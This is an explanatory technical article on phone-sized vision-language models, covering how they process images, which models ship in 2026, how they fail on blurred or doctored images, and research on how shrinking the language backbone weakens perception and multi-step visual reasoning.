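# Small vision-language models on phones: how they fail on degraded images, adversarial inputs and multi-step visual reasoning

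## Vision-language models that run on phones

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question, and answers in text. For example, a user can photograph a restaurant receipt, type "How much was the tip?" and get the answer "4.50". The most capable models run in data centres, and the phone sends them the photo. Smaller ones run on the phone itself, so the photo never leaves the device, the answer doesn't require a network connection, and the app's maker doesn't pay for a server.

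Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Here, a phone-sized model is a vision-language model that uses at most about 4 billion parameters per request. This limit is based on what phones can run. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could by 2026 run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters if each parameter takes up 4 bits.

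Phones have only recently begun to run language models that accept images. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented Pixel Screenshots, an app that uses Gemini Nano, Google's model for phones, to help search a user's saved screenshots. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), described a model of about 3 billion parameters for Apple devices that accepts images as well as text.

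### From photo to answer

Phone-sized models generally follow the same steps in the same order to process a photo, and a phone's limits on memory, heat and delay affect every step.

The photo of the receipt may hold 12 million pixels, far more than such a model can process in reasonable time. Software therefore either resizes the photo or tiles it, cutting it into pieces that are processed separately. Resizing takes much less computation than tiling but blurs small print. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B*, a model of about 3 billion parameters, splits large images into pieces of 512 by 512 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole image to preserve the receipt's layout.

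The next component, the vision encoder, is a network that turns an image into a list of numerical vectors. It typically divides the image into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, computes a vector for each, and then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a smudged digit also includes information about its surroundings. Doubling the image's width and height produces four times as many squares and, if the encoder compares every square with every other, sixteen times as many comparisons. This makes the user wait longer for the first word of the response, so developers use small encoders. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* describes one with 400 million parameters. The newsletter article *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports that the encoder in Apple's 2025 phone model had 300 million parameters, compared with 1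 billion in its server model's encoder.

A projector, usually a small network, then converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, the vectors that the language model reads alongside the words of the question. The projector can also merge neighbouring vectors to reduce their number. Liquid AI reports that its earlier LFM2-VL models convert an image of 256 by 384 pixels into 96 visual tokens, and one of 1000 by 3000 pixels, about the proportions of a long till receipt, into 1,020. The second image has about thirty times the pixels but fewer than eleven times the tokens, so each token represents nearly three times as many pixels. Developers can adjust the limits to trade accuracy against delay, which the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists among the main features of the series.

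The language backbone is a language model that takes the encoded image and the question and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It holds most of the parameters and stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, including visual tokens, in the KV cache. More visual tokens therefore make the cache larger. Apple's 2025 phone model shares parts of this cache between layers to save memory.

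The chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory for each new token, so the same model runs at very different speeds on different machines. Liquid AI measured its LFM2.5-VL-3B at 228 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max laptop chip and 20 on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. At 20 tokens a second, a 40-token answer takes two seconds, and writing out 1,000 tokens of working first would add 50 seconds.

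Memory is the harder limit. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 6 gigabytes, and the phone also needs memory for its operating system and open apps. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, reduces this to 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, but it can reduce accuracy, depending on the model and the method. Heat matters most in long sessions, because a phone has no fan and slows its chip when it gets too warm. 9to5Google (2026) quotes Google as promising that its newest models for phones use "up to 60% less battery" than earlier versions, which would also mean less heat, since nearly all the electricity a chip draws ends up as heat.

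### What ships in late 2026

The third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which Apple built in collaboration with Google, includes two models for Apple devices. AFM 3 Core is dense, meaning it uses all of its 3 billion parameters for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request, so it counts as phone-sized here.

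Even at 4 bits, 20 billion parameters would not fit in a phone's working memory alongside everything else, so Apple stores the full model in flash, which is slower. Other mixture-of-experts models divide most of their parameters into groups ("experts") and choose a few groups for each token, but flash is too slow for that. In Apple's model, a small block selects a set of experts when the model reads the prompt. The phone copies them into working memory, where they join a large share of parameters that are always in use. Together they act as an ordinary dense model, and the selection changes only occasionally while the model writes.

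There is little independent evidence on this kind of design. *Paging the Experts* (2026) showed that a text model stored in flash could generate text on one iPhone, but it explicitly does not claim that this saves energy or gives better answers than a smaller model held entirely in memory. Apple says Core Advanced uses 1 billion active parameters for its speech features but gives no figure for questions about images, although the newsletter article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists images among the model's inputs.

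Apple also runs AFM 3 models on servers and assigns its most demanding uses, including complex reasoning, to the largest. An iPhone feature may therefore use a server model instead of either on-device model, so a good answer about a photographed chart is not necessarily evidence of what the phone's own model can do.

Google's counterpart is Gemini Nano, which apps on Android phones can use. The latest version, Gemini Nano 4, comes in two forms that Google built on the smallest models in Gemma 4, its family of openly downloadable models. "Fast" derives from Gemma 4 E2B and "Full" from Gemma 4 E4B. On Android, both Gemma models take text, images and audio, according to Android Developers, Google's site for app makers. The E stands for "effective parameters", the number active while the model runs. The total number of parameters is larger, and a comparison table in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3*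 (2026) lists it as 8 billion for E4B.

Reported memory requirements for Gemma 4 E2B and E4B differ. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* gives about 1.3 gigabytes for E2B and 2.5 for E4B after quantization, on phones with 6 and 8 gigabytes of memory respectively. Android Authority, which tried the preview on a Pixel 10 Pro XL, gives 4.2 and 5.9 gigabytes, on phones with 12 or more. The lower figures may count only the effective parameters. App developers would do well to measure the memory used by the build that the phone actually loads.

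Only a few phones support Gemini Nano 4. Li (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, counted seven in Google's developer documentation at the end of August, all from Google and Samsung. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, warned owners of older flagships not to expect a software update to add support. Even on a listed phone, the model may be a preview for outside developers. 石井 (2026), in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*, reported on 6 November that a new entry in the Pixel 11's developer settings let them try it. Gemini Nano in general is more widespread. ケータイ Watch's *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026) also lists high-end phones from Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp that have it.

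Google also released a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the Pixel 10's AI processor. In one demonstrated use, "Ask Image", the model identifies objects and plants in a photo without an internet connection.

Other models are open, meaning anyone can download their parameters. On 27 October 2026, Liquid AI released LFM3, a family of six models of around 2 billion parameters, all built from one text model. One of the six, LFM3-VL-2B, handles images. The company trained its own vision encoder for the family and chose the architecture partly by timing candidates on two phones, the Galaxy S26 Ultra and the OnePlus 15. The text model takes about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits. According to ASCII.jp, the licence does not cover commercial use by companies with annual revenue of 10 million dollars or more.

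| Model | Parameters | Phones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion, all active | Apple's overview names no phones | Apple |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion in flash, 1 to 4 billion active | iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and iPhone Air (a list from before the iPhone 18) | Apple; phones from *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* |
| Gemini Nano 4, Fast and Full | about 2 and 4 billion effective | Pixel 11, 11 Pro, 11 Pro XL, 11 Pro Fold; Galaxy Z Flip8, Z Fold8, Z Fold8 Ultra | 9to5Google; phones from Li |
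| Gemini Nano, third version | not stated | Pixel 10, Galaxy S26 | 9to5Google |
| Gemma 4 E2B for Pixel | about 2 billion effective | Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL, 10 Pro Fold | 9to5Google |
| LFM3-VL-2B | about 2 billion | no fixed list; design search included two Android phones | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | about 3 billion | no fixed list; maker's speed test on the Galaxy S26 Ultra | Liquid AI |

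### A blurred receipt, a doctored label and a chart

The simplest reason for a phone-sized model to misread a receipt is a bad photo, taken with a shaky hand or in a dark restaurant. Researchers call a change to an image a corruption if nobody designed it to fool the model. Examples include blur, noise, resizing and rotation. A related problem is the out-of-distribution image, which differs from the training images in quality, viewpoint, style or content, such as a handwritten bill in a script that was rare in the training photos. The usual measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on the changed ones, in percentage points. If a model reads the total correctly on 80 of 100 sharp receipts and on 62 of the same receipts after blurring, its accuracy drop is 18 points. A poor model can show a small drop because its accuracy on clean images was already low,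 so the drop means little without the clean accuracy.

Suppose a shopper with an allergy photographs a jar of hazelnut spread. The label clearly shows nuts, but somebody has added a sticker that reads "nut free", and the model answers that the spread is safe. This is a typographic attack, in which an attacker places misleading words in the scene or the image so that the model follows the words instead of the picture. An attacker with access to the image file can also use an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that is computed to make the model answer wrongly and is often too faint for a person to notice. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches a stated goal, so it depends on which goal is chosen. If the goal is the answer "nut free", a model that mistakes the jar for shoe polish has still failed the shopper, but its error does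 not raise the rate.

The model can get a question about a chart wrong even when the image is sharp and has not been manipulated. To answer "By how much did March sales exceed the average of January and February?", it must read three bars, average two of them and subtract. Suppose it reads each bar correctly 90 percent of the time, and that its errors are independent. It then reads all three correctly only 73 percent of the time, before any errors in arithmetic. Scores on such questions can also overstate how well a model reads charts, because the language backbone may produce a plausible answer from the wording alone. Visual gain, the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy without it, corrects for this. A model that scores 70 percent with the chart and 45 percent without it has a visual gain of 25 points.

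In all these cases the user would be better off if the model indicated that its answer was uncertain. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred answers it gives with 90 percent confidence will be correct.

### What the makers publish about images

Apple asks in-house graders to compare answers from two of its own models. For image questions, they judge how well a model can "identify, extract, and reason about visual content". Excluding ties, they preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor in more than 61 percent of image comparisons. On text, they preferred the new model in 45.6 percent of comparisons and the old one in 23.3 percent, which gives the new model 66 percent when ties are excluded. The image gain therefore looks somewhat smaller than the text gain. It is also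 much smaller than the image gain Apple reports for its server model, AFM 3 Cloud, whose new version won about 80 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. These percentages don't measure how often answers were correct or how Apple's models compare with anyone else's. For Core Advanced, Apple's overview reports results on speech but not on images.

The same overview promised a technical report with benchmarks for later in the summer of 2026. Searches in November did not turn one up.

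Liquid AI comes closest to acknowledging that images like a blurred receipt cause problems. In its developer guide, the company says that reading text works best when the image is "not blurry, rotated, or heavily compressed", and recommends cropping dense documents to the relevant part. The guide gives no figures for this, so a developer cannot tell whether a slight tilt lowers accuracy by one point or thirty. Liquid AI does publish benchmark tables for LFM2.5-VL-3B, and concludes from them that the model is strong at locating objects and at reading screens and documents. In the model card, it recommends against using the model for tasks that rely heavily on reasoning, which include many chart questions.

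According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Google Pushes Multimodal AI Further Onto Edge Devices with Gemma 4*, Google's model card for Gemma 4 lists charts, handwriting, screens and documents among the image tasks the model supports. The list does not show how much accuracy falls when the photo is poor.

We found no results on corrupted or adversarial images for Apple's or Liquid AI's current phone models. Outside researchers can measure how often an iPhone misreads blurred receipts, but the most direct way to compute an adversarial perturbation requires the model's parameters, which Apple does not release. Researchers mostly study open models on servers instead, where thousands of trials take hours rather than weeks. How far their findings apply to a phone depends on the model it runs. Gemma 4 E2B is a fair stand-in for Gemini Nano 4 Fast, which derives from it, although Google may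 have compressed or tuned the phone version differently. Apple's models have no comparable open counterpart.

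## How shrinking the language model weakens perception

The language backbone holds most of a vision-language model's parameters, so shrinking it is the obvious way to fit a model onto a phone. In the experiments reported in *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025), a smaller backbone damaged perception (extracting what is in the image) about as much as reasoning (working out an answer from it), even though the vision encoder was the same.

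### One encoder, four backbones

The small and large models that a company releases often differ in vision encoder and training data as well as in language model, so comparing them can't show what the language model contributes. Endo and Yeung-Levy therefore trained their own models, using four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open language models, with 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters (8B, 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B). They connected each to the same vision encoder, SigLIP, through a small projector.

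All four models then went through the same training. The first stage adjusted only the projector. The later stages adjusted every parameter, first on 574,000 single-image examples and then on 309,000 multi-image examples mixed with 150,000 of the single-image ones. The encoder was identical in all four models at the start, but training changed it along with the rest of each model. The training data covered every task in the test, so a small model could not fail a task simply because it had never been trained on it.

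Shrinking the language model from 8B to 0.6B parameters lowered scores only slightly on most tasks. But scores fell by 48 percent on grounding, in which the model must locate a named object, and by 38 percent on NIGHTS, a perceptual similarity test in which it must choose which of two images looks more like a third. Scores changed far less on ScienceQA, which tests science knowledge, and on GQA, which contains general questions about photos.

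Endo and Yeung-Levy then compared each task's loss from shrinking the language model with its visual gain, which is how much worse the 8B model does without the image. For most tasks, the loss increased roughly linearly with the visual gain. If shrinking had mainly removed knowledge, the largest losses should have been on questions that the model could answer from the text alone.

The exception was ImageNet, where the model names the main object in a photo. Accuracy was near zero without the image, but the 0.6B model did very well when given the image. Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest that this kind of perception is simple and that the model was trained on many examples of it, since ImageNet made up a large share of the training data. A small model may therefore do well in an app that needs one simple visual skill, such as sorting photos by subject, if its training included enough examples.

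### Testing perception and reasoning separately

A wrong answer about a chart may come from misreading the bars or from comparing them badly. To tell these apart, Endo and Yeung-Levy adapted a two-stage test that Qiao, Duan and colleagues introduced in *Prism* (2024). For the question "What is the value of the smallest bar?", it works as follows:

1. A text model turns the question into a note on what to look for, such as "the heights of all bars and their values". Endo and Yeung-Levy always used Qwen3-8B for this, so every model they tested received the same note.
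2. The vision-language model under test, here called the extractor, receives the image and the note but not the question. It writes a description of the image.
3. A text-only model, the reasoner, receives the description and the question but not the image, and picks one of the answer options.

If only the extractor shrinks, the reasoner is unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from worse descriptions. Shrinking only the reasoner leaves the descriptions unchanged, so any loss must come from how the reasoner uses them.

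Endo and Yeung-Levy used multiple-choice versions of six tasks that the models had trained on ("in-domain" tasks), plus MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data whose questions require the image. They left out grounding and ImageNet, which they regarded as purely perceptual. Shrinking only the extractor from 8B to 0.6B lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on the in-domain tasks and by 7 on MMStar.

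Shrinking only the reasoner had a similar effect. Even on MMStar's logical reasoning questions, a smaller extractor hurt performance about as much as a smaller reasoner, or more, because the reasoner cannot recover a fact that the description omits or gets wrong. On mathematics questions, however, the extractor's size hardly mattered, probably because the difficulty is mostly in the calculation.

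The 0.6B backbone is smaller than those in the phone models described above, which have roughly 2 to 4 billion active parameters, so the loss from 8B to 0.6B probably overstates what a phone user would notice. When Endo and Yeung-Levy shrank their extractor only as far as 1.7B, accuracy on MMStar fell by 3.3 points. They repeated the test on two families of released models, comparing sizes that share a vision encoder. InternVL2.5 lost 4.3 points between 8B and 2B. Gemma 3, the generation before the models Gemini Nano 4 is based on, lost 5.3 points between 12B and 4B.

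### Details that do not survive being put into words

The extractor has to describe what it perceives, so the two-stage test cannot separate details the model missed from details it saw but didn't mention. In one example, Qiao and colleagues asked two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a family of open models, to pay attention to a man's hair. The version with a 7B backbone described his shirt and clapping hands but not his hair, while the version with a 34B backbone described the hair's length, texture and colour. Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger models' advantage mainly to fuller descriptions and better instruction following. Some of the 15 points that Endo and Yeung-Levy attribute to perception may have the same cause.

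A detailed description can still omit the fact needed to answer a question. In one of Endo and Yeung-Levy's examples, three people in a photo are playing guitar. The extractor described two guitarists and a third musician "also playing an instrument", so the reasoner answered two. In another, the question was about the shoes of the basketball player closest to the camera. The description included a player's orange sneakers but not which player was closest, and the reasoner chose orange when the correct answer was grey.

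In Endo and Yeung-Levy's tests, the 0.6B model's scores depended heavily on whether it answered questions itself or described the image for a 4B reasoner to answer. On OCR-VQA, which asks about the text on book covers, the score was 41.1 percent when the model answered and 71.8 percent when the reasoner did, so the model had extracted much more than its own answers showed. On TextVQA, which asks about text in everyday photos, using the reasoner lowered the score from 71.3 to 50.7 percent, presumably because the descriptions often left out the words in question. A team that tests a small model in only one of these ways could easily misjudge how well it reads text.

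Passing on the vision-language model's internal vectors instead of its text output could avoid the loss. *Latent-Lens* (2026) reports that a small language model scored 35.2 percent on GQA with text and 65.4 percent with vectors. But the small model that received text had no training for the task, so the 30-point difference can't all be due to the use of text.

### The skill-capacity hypothesis

A smaller backbone receives much the same information from the encoder but extracts less from it. Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest that this is because of how these models learn. Visual instruction tuning, the usual training method, uses many kinds of questions about images, and each kind may require its own skill. Finding the label on a chart's axis, for example, has little in common with judging which of two photos is more like a third. A small model may be able to learn only a limited number of these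 skills.

The idea comes from the "quantization model" of neural scaling, a theory in which a network's ability is made up of separate units and the network's size limits how many it can learn. ("Quantization" here does not mean storing numbers in fewer bits.) The idea would help explain the ImageNet exception, since a small model could use its limited capacity for a skill it needed constantly during training.

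If the hypothesis is right, small models should improve when training asks for the same kind of output every time. Endo and Yeung-Levy tested this by training their extractors further on 950,000 image descriptions. Performance then dropped less as the language model shrank, and when paired with an 8B reasoner, the 0.6B and 1.7B extractors beat models of the same size that answered directly.

We would expect the same result if the hypothesis were false and the extractors had simply benefited from practice at writing descriptions, which the two-stage test requires. They may also have learned from the larger models that wrote the training text. The amount of data is a less likely explanation. In a later experiment, a system trained on about 400,000 more targeted examples scored 78.0 percent on the in-domain tasks, while one trained on 2 million examples, including the descriptions, scored 75.0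 percent. The two scored almost the same on MMStar.

A more direct test would keep the amount of data constant, vary the number of visual tasks in it, and check whether small models fall further behind as that number grows. Endo and Yeung-Levy report no such experiment. Their hypothesis is plausible and led them to a useful training method, but the evidence doesn't show that the number of skills is what limits small models.

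### Does earlier work contradict this?

Qiao and colleagues concluded that open models perceive about equally well whatever the size of their backbone. In their two-stage test on MMStar, LLaVA-1.5 scored 38.1 percent with a 7B backbone and 37.0 percent with a 13B backbone. LLaVA-NeXT scored 40.3 percent with a 7B backbone and 44.0 percent with a 34B backbone, a difference of 3.7 points. When the two LLaVA-NeXT models answered directly, the difference was 14 points. It was reasonable to infer that the larger backbone helped mostly with reasoning.

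The LLaVA-NeXT result is closer to Endo and Yeung-Levy's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Going from 34B to 7B is a little more than two halvings of the backbone, and LLaVA-NeXT lost about 1.6 points per halving. Going from 8B to 0.6B is nearly four halvings, so Endo and Yeung-Levy's 7-point loss on MMStar is about 1.9 points per halving. The comparison is rough, because the two LLaVA-NeXT backbones come from different developers. Still, a loss that looks negligible between two server models can add up by the time a model is small enough for a phone. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't fit this account, because it showed no such loss.

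The choice of reasoner can also hide a difference in perception. Qiao and colleagues trained two extractors, with backbones of 1.8B and 7B parameters. With ChatGPT as the reasoner, the smaller extractor scored 43.3 percent on MMStar and the larger scored 43.7 percent. With Llama 3 70B, a large open model, the scores were 42.0 and 45.9 percent. Llama 3 apparently made better use of the larger extractor's descriptions.

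### What studies from 2026 add

Searches in November 2026 found no exact repeat of Endo and Yeung-Levy's experiment. In the closest study, *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 150 vision-language models from 34 backbones, all with a SigLIP encoder and the same training recipe. A backbone's scores on text benchmarks were a better predictor of how well it would learn to handle images than its parameter count was. On two families of backbones, replacing the parameter count with a measure of text ability reduced the error in predicting training loss from 0.0383 to 0.0087.

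An earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Multimodal Assistant with Small Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), also supports this. It compared models built on Phi-2 and Pythia, backbones of nearly equal size, and the Phi-2 version did markedly better on all but one benchmark. The effect of size in Endo and Yeung-Levy's study therefore includes the effect of the smaller Qwen3 models' weaker text ability, and a phone maker with a better 3B backbone might lose less performance than their results imply. But Li and colleagues' main measure is an average over 35 benchmarks, which can't show whether a weak backbone harms perception or reasoning more.

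*Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (2026) offers some evidence against a strong link between backbone and perception. The study replaced one generation of Meta's LLaMA backbones with the next while keeping the image data and training method the same. Reasoning and instruction following improved most, and low-level perception barely improved. However, the study varied the backbone's generation, and a newer backbone may be better at text without having more capacity for visual skills.

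*Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a campus robot system whose language model receives only text. Separate detectors find nearby objects and measure their distance, and software converts the results into text. When the language model shrank from 7B to 3B, this system's accuracy fell by about 2 points, while that of an ordinary vision-language model fell by more than 5. This fits the view that weaker perception causes part of the loss in small vision-language models. However, unlike the vision-language model, the detectors had been trained on the same kind of scene.

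Two other studies compare released models, which differ in more than their backbones. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models with backbones from 1B to 72B and fitted their error rates with the formula

error = *e* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*R*^*β*

where *N* is the size of the backbone, *R* is the number of visual tokens, and *e* is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. A larger *α* means that error depends more steeply on the size of the backbone. Its median was 0.19 for the InternVL models and 0.59 for the QwenVL models, leaving out fits that gave no usable estimate. At those values, shrinking a backbone from 8B to 2B would multiply the size-dependent part of the error by 1.3 for InternVL and 2.3 for QwenVL.

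The remaining error *e* averaged 0.073 on perception tasks and 0.155 on reasoning tasks, but a minority of tasks with very high values caused the difference. For most kinds of image, *e* was almost zero on reading text and identifying objects. Larger models with more visual tokens can evidently avoid most such errors, which suggests that shrinking a model to fit a phone brings many of them back.

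But larger models do not always perceive better. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from four families on narrow categories of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, a smaller model clearly beat a larger one from the same family. The rate was highest on BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, at 14.4 percent. On BLINK's jigsaw puzzles, the 4B version of Molmo 2 scored 79.3 percent and the 8B version scored 58.7 percent.

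Such reversals were rare between the smallest and largest models of each family, where the smaller was clearly ahead in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Saxena and colleagues could not tell whether size or some other difference between the released models caused the reversals, and they call for a controlled study of models of several sizes trained with the same published recipe. A product team choosing between a 2B and a 4B model therefore has reason to test both on its app's own images.

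None of these studies shows what happens when the encoder shrinks along with the backbone, as it does between Apple's 2025 server and phone models. But *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a better encoder raised scores by 4.5 points on telling similar categories apart, provided the projector had its own round of training first. Phone models may therefore lose some perception because of their smaller encoders as well as their smaller backbones.

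### Extract+Think and its cost on a phone

Endo and Yeung-Levy's remedy, Extract+Think, keeps the two stages of the test and improves each. For the first stage, they developed visual extraction tuning, which trains the extractor to describe the details that a question depends on. For example, a training example might pair a photo of a skier with the question "What color is the snow?" and its answer. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, turns the question and answer into a statement, then writes a detailed description of the photo that includes that statement. The small extractor learns to produce this description when prompted to pay attention to the colour of the snow.

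They made 382,000 such examples and used them to further train extractors already trained on ordinary image descriptions. With an 8B reasoner, this further training raised the 0.6B extractor's scores by 5.2 points on the in-domain tasks and 3.6 on MMStar. The 1.7B extractor gained 4.1 points on the in-domain tasks and 4.6 on MMStar.

The second improvement is to let the reasoner write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which required no training on images. Endo and Yeung-Levy limited this reasoning to 4,096 tokens and blocked words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which Qwen3 tends to use to start rechecking its answer. Step-by-step reasoning helped reasoners of every size on MMStar, but only the 1.7B and 4B ones on the in-domain tasks. Endo and Yeung-Levy therefore made the reasoner larger than the extractor in both versions of the final system.

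The table gives accuracy in percent from Endo and Yeung-Levy's comparison. Where a system has two backbones, the extractor's comes first.

| System | Backbone | Visual training examples | In-domain tasks | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their model, answering directly | 1.7B | 1.0 million | 76.8 | 40.9 |
| Two stages, neither improvement | 1.7B + 4B | 1.0 million | 69.4 | 39.4 |
| Extract+Think, smaller | 0.6B + 1.7B | 2.4 million | 80.3 | 46.6 |
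| Extract+Think, larger | 1.7B + 4B | 2.4 million | 85.3 | 52.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, answering directly | 0.5B | 8.8 million | 71.1 | 39.0 |
| InternVL2.5, answering directly | 0.5B | 64 million | 83.2 | 48.2 |

Without the improvements, splitting the work between a 1.7B extractor and a 4B reasoner led to a lower score than using the 1.7B model alone. Splitting does seem to help with some images. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports gains of 11 to 13 points on three sets of abstract puzzles when a model described the image before solving the puzzle, perhaps because simple shapes are easier to describe completely than photos.

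The comparison with InternVL2.5 most weakens the case for using Extract+Think on a phone. With a single 0.5B backbone, InternVL2.5 beats the smaller Extract+Think system on both measures, although it needed about 27 times as many visual training examples. Extract+Think is attractive to a developer with little training data, but less so to one who can download a small model that is already trained.

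Running two models also takes more memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller system's backbones need about 1.2 gigabytes and the larger system's about 2.9, not counting the vision encoder and the KV cache. The larger system's backbones total 5.7 billion parameters, too many for a flagship phone to run together. A phone could load the extractor and the reasoner one after the other, but the user would have to wait while it did so.

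Generating the extra text takes longer still. Endo and Yeung-Levy found that models that answered directly were faster because they wrote far fewer tokens, but they measured delay on a server chip and give no figures for phones. At the 20 tokens a second that Liquid AI measured on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, a 200-token description would take 10 seconds, and a reasoner that used all 4,096 tokens would add almost three and a half minutes.

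A developer could set a much lower token limit for simple questions. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), lowering Qwen3-VL-4B's limit from 1,024 tokens to 300 changed its score on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photos, by less than one point with each of eight prompting methods. Some questions need no written reasoning. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that a version of the same model trained to reason at length could answer 36.7 percent of 1,000 sampled questions correctly without its reasoning stage. An app would save the reasoning time only if it could recognise such questions before answering.

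## Multi-step visual reasoning in small and large models

Endo and Yeung-Levy varied only the language backbone, but the released models an app developer must choose from also differ in their encoders and training. Among those models, how much worse a smaller one does depends heavily on the question. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the 2B version of Qwen3-VL scores 3 points below the 32B version on questions about documents, but 28 points below it on questions that require reasoning about a chart.

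### One question in four steps

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, includes a geometry problem in its model card for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026. A picture shows a square with a circle centred on each corner. The two big circles touch each other, and they also touch the two little circles. How many times larger is the big radius than the little one? The five options include 2.5 and 1 + √2, which is about 2.41. The solution has four steps:

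1. Reading: the big circles sit at opposite corners of the square.
2. Relating: the big circles touch on the diagonal, so two big radii equal the diagonal. A big and a little circle touch on a side, so one radius of each adds up to the side.
3. Calculating: if the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, the big radius is about 0.707 and the little one about 0.293. The ratio is about 2.41.
4. Answering: the matching option is 1 + √2, and the nearby 2.5 is wrong.

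A mistake at any step usually makes the final answer wrong. But a model could get this question right without the picture. If the big circles were on the same side of the square, the equations would make all four circles equal, which contradicts the question. A model can therefore infer from the wording alone that the big circles are at opposite corners. A high score on such problems is weak evidence of good vision unless the tester also measures visual gain.

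### Scores by model size

MATH-Vision consists of problems from mathematics competitions. MathVista has mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and photos. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions from many subjects, with up to ten answer options. CharXiv has two kinds of questions about charts from scientific papers. Descriptive questions are about one visible fact, such as an axis label, while reasoning questions require combining several. VisualPuzzles contains logic puzzles that need little outside knowledge.

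The table gives scores in percent. In "thinking" mode the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in "direct" mode it answers immediately. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives thinking scores at the highest image resolution the models support. The direct scores come from Liquid AI, which tested its own model alongside its competitors'.

| Model | Mode | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MATH-Vision | CharXiv reasoning | VisualPuzzles | Source |
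|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | thinking | 44.2 | – | 52.4 | – | – | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 E4B | thinking | 52.6 | – | 59.5 | – | – | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 12B | thinking | 69.1 | – | 79.7 | – | – | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 31B | thinking | 76.9 | – | 85.6 | – | – | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | thinking | 42.5 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 37.1 | 37.4 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
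| Qwen3-VL-4B | thinking | 57.0 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | thinking | 68.1 | 85.9 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 54.7 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | thinking | 69.3 | 85.8 | 74.6 | 66.1 | 57.2 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| GPT-5 (2025) | thinking | 78.4 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 81.1 | 57.3 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5-4B | thinking | 66.3 | 85.1 | 74.6 | 70.8 | – | Qwen |
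| Qwen3.5-9B | thinking | 70.1 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.0 | – | Qwen |
| Gemma 4 E2B | direct | 26.9 | 37.8 | – | – | – | Liquid AI |
| Gemma 4 E4B | direct | 32.6 | 45.2 | – | – | – | Liquid AI |
| Qwen3.5-4B | direct | 36.0 | 63.6 | – | – | – | Liquid AI |
| InternVL3.5-2B | direct | 21.3 | 56.8 | – | – | – | Liquid AI |
| InternVL3.5-4B | direct | 22.7 | 67.1 | – | – | – | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | direct | 30.5 | 68.5 | – | – | – | Liquid AI |

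Gemma 4 E2B trails the 31B model by about 33 points on both tests, and E4B trails it by about 25. The backbone may not be the only cause, since the Gemma 4 family uses vision encoders of two sizes, 150 and 550 million parameters. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 4B model trails the 32B model by 10 to 15 points on three of the five tests and by about 6 points on the other two. The 2B model's gaps are roughly two to three times as large. Models larger than 32B score only slightly better than the 32B model.

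A newer small model can match an older large one. Qwen3.5-4B scores the same as Qwen3-VL-235B on MATH-Vision and higher on CharXiv's reasoning questions. Qwen3.5-4B barely counts as phone-sized, because Liquid AI puts its total at 4.7 billion parameters. GPT-5 is from 2025, so today's largest closed models probably lead by more than its row shows.

LFM3-VL-2B is missing because ASCII.jp's report on its launch gives scores only for the family's text model. That model has 1.7 billion parameters and scored 63 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 80 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

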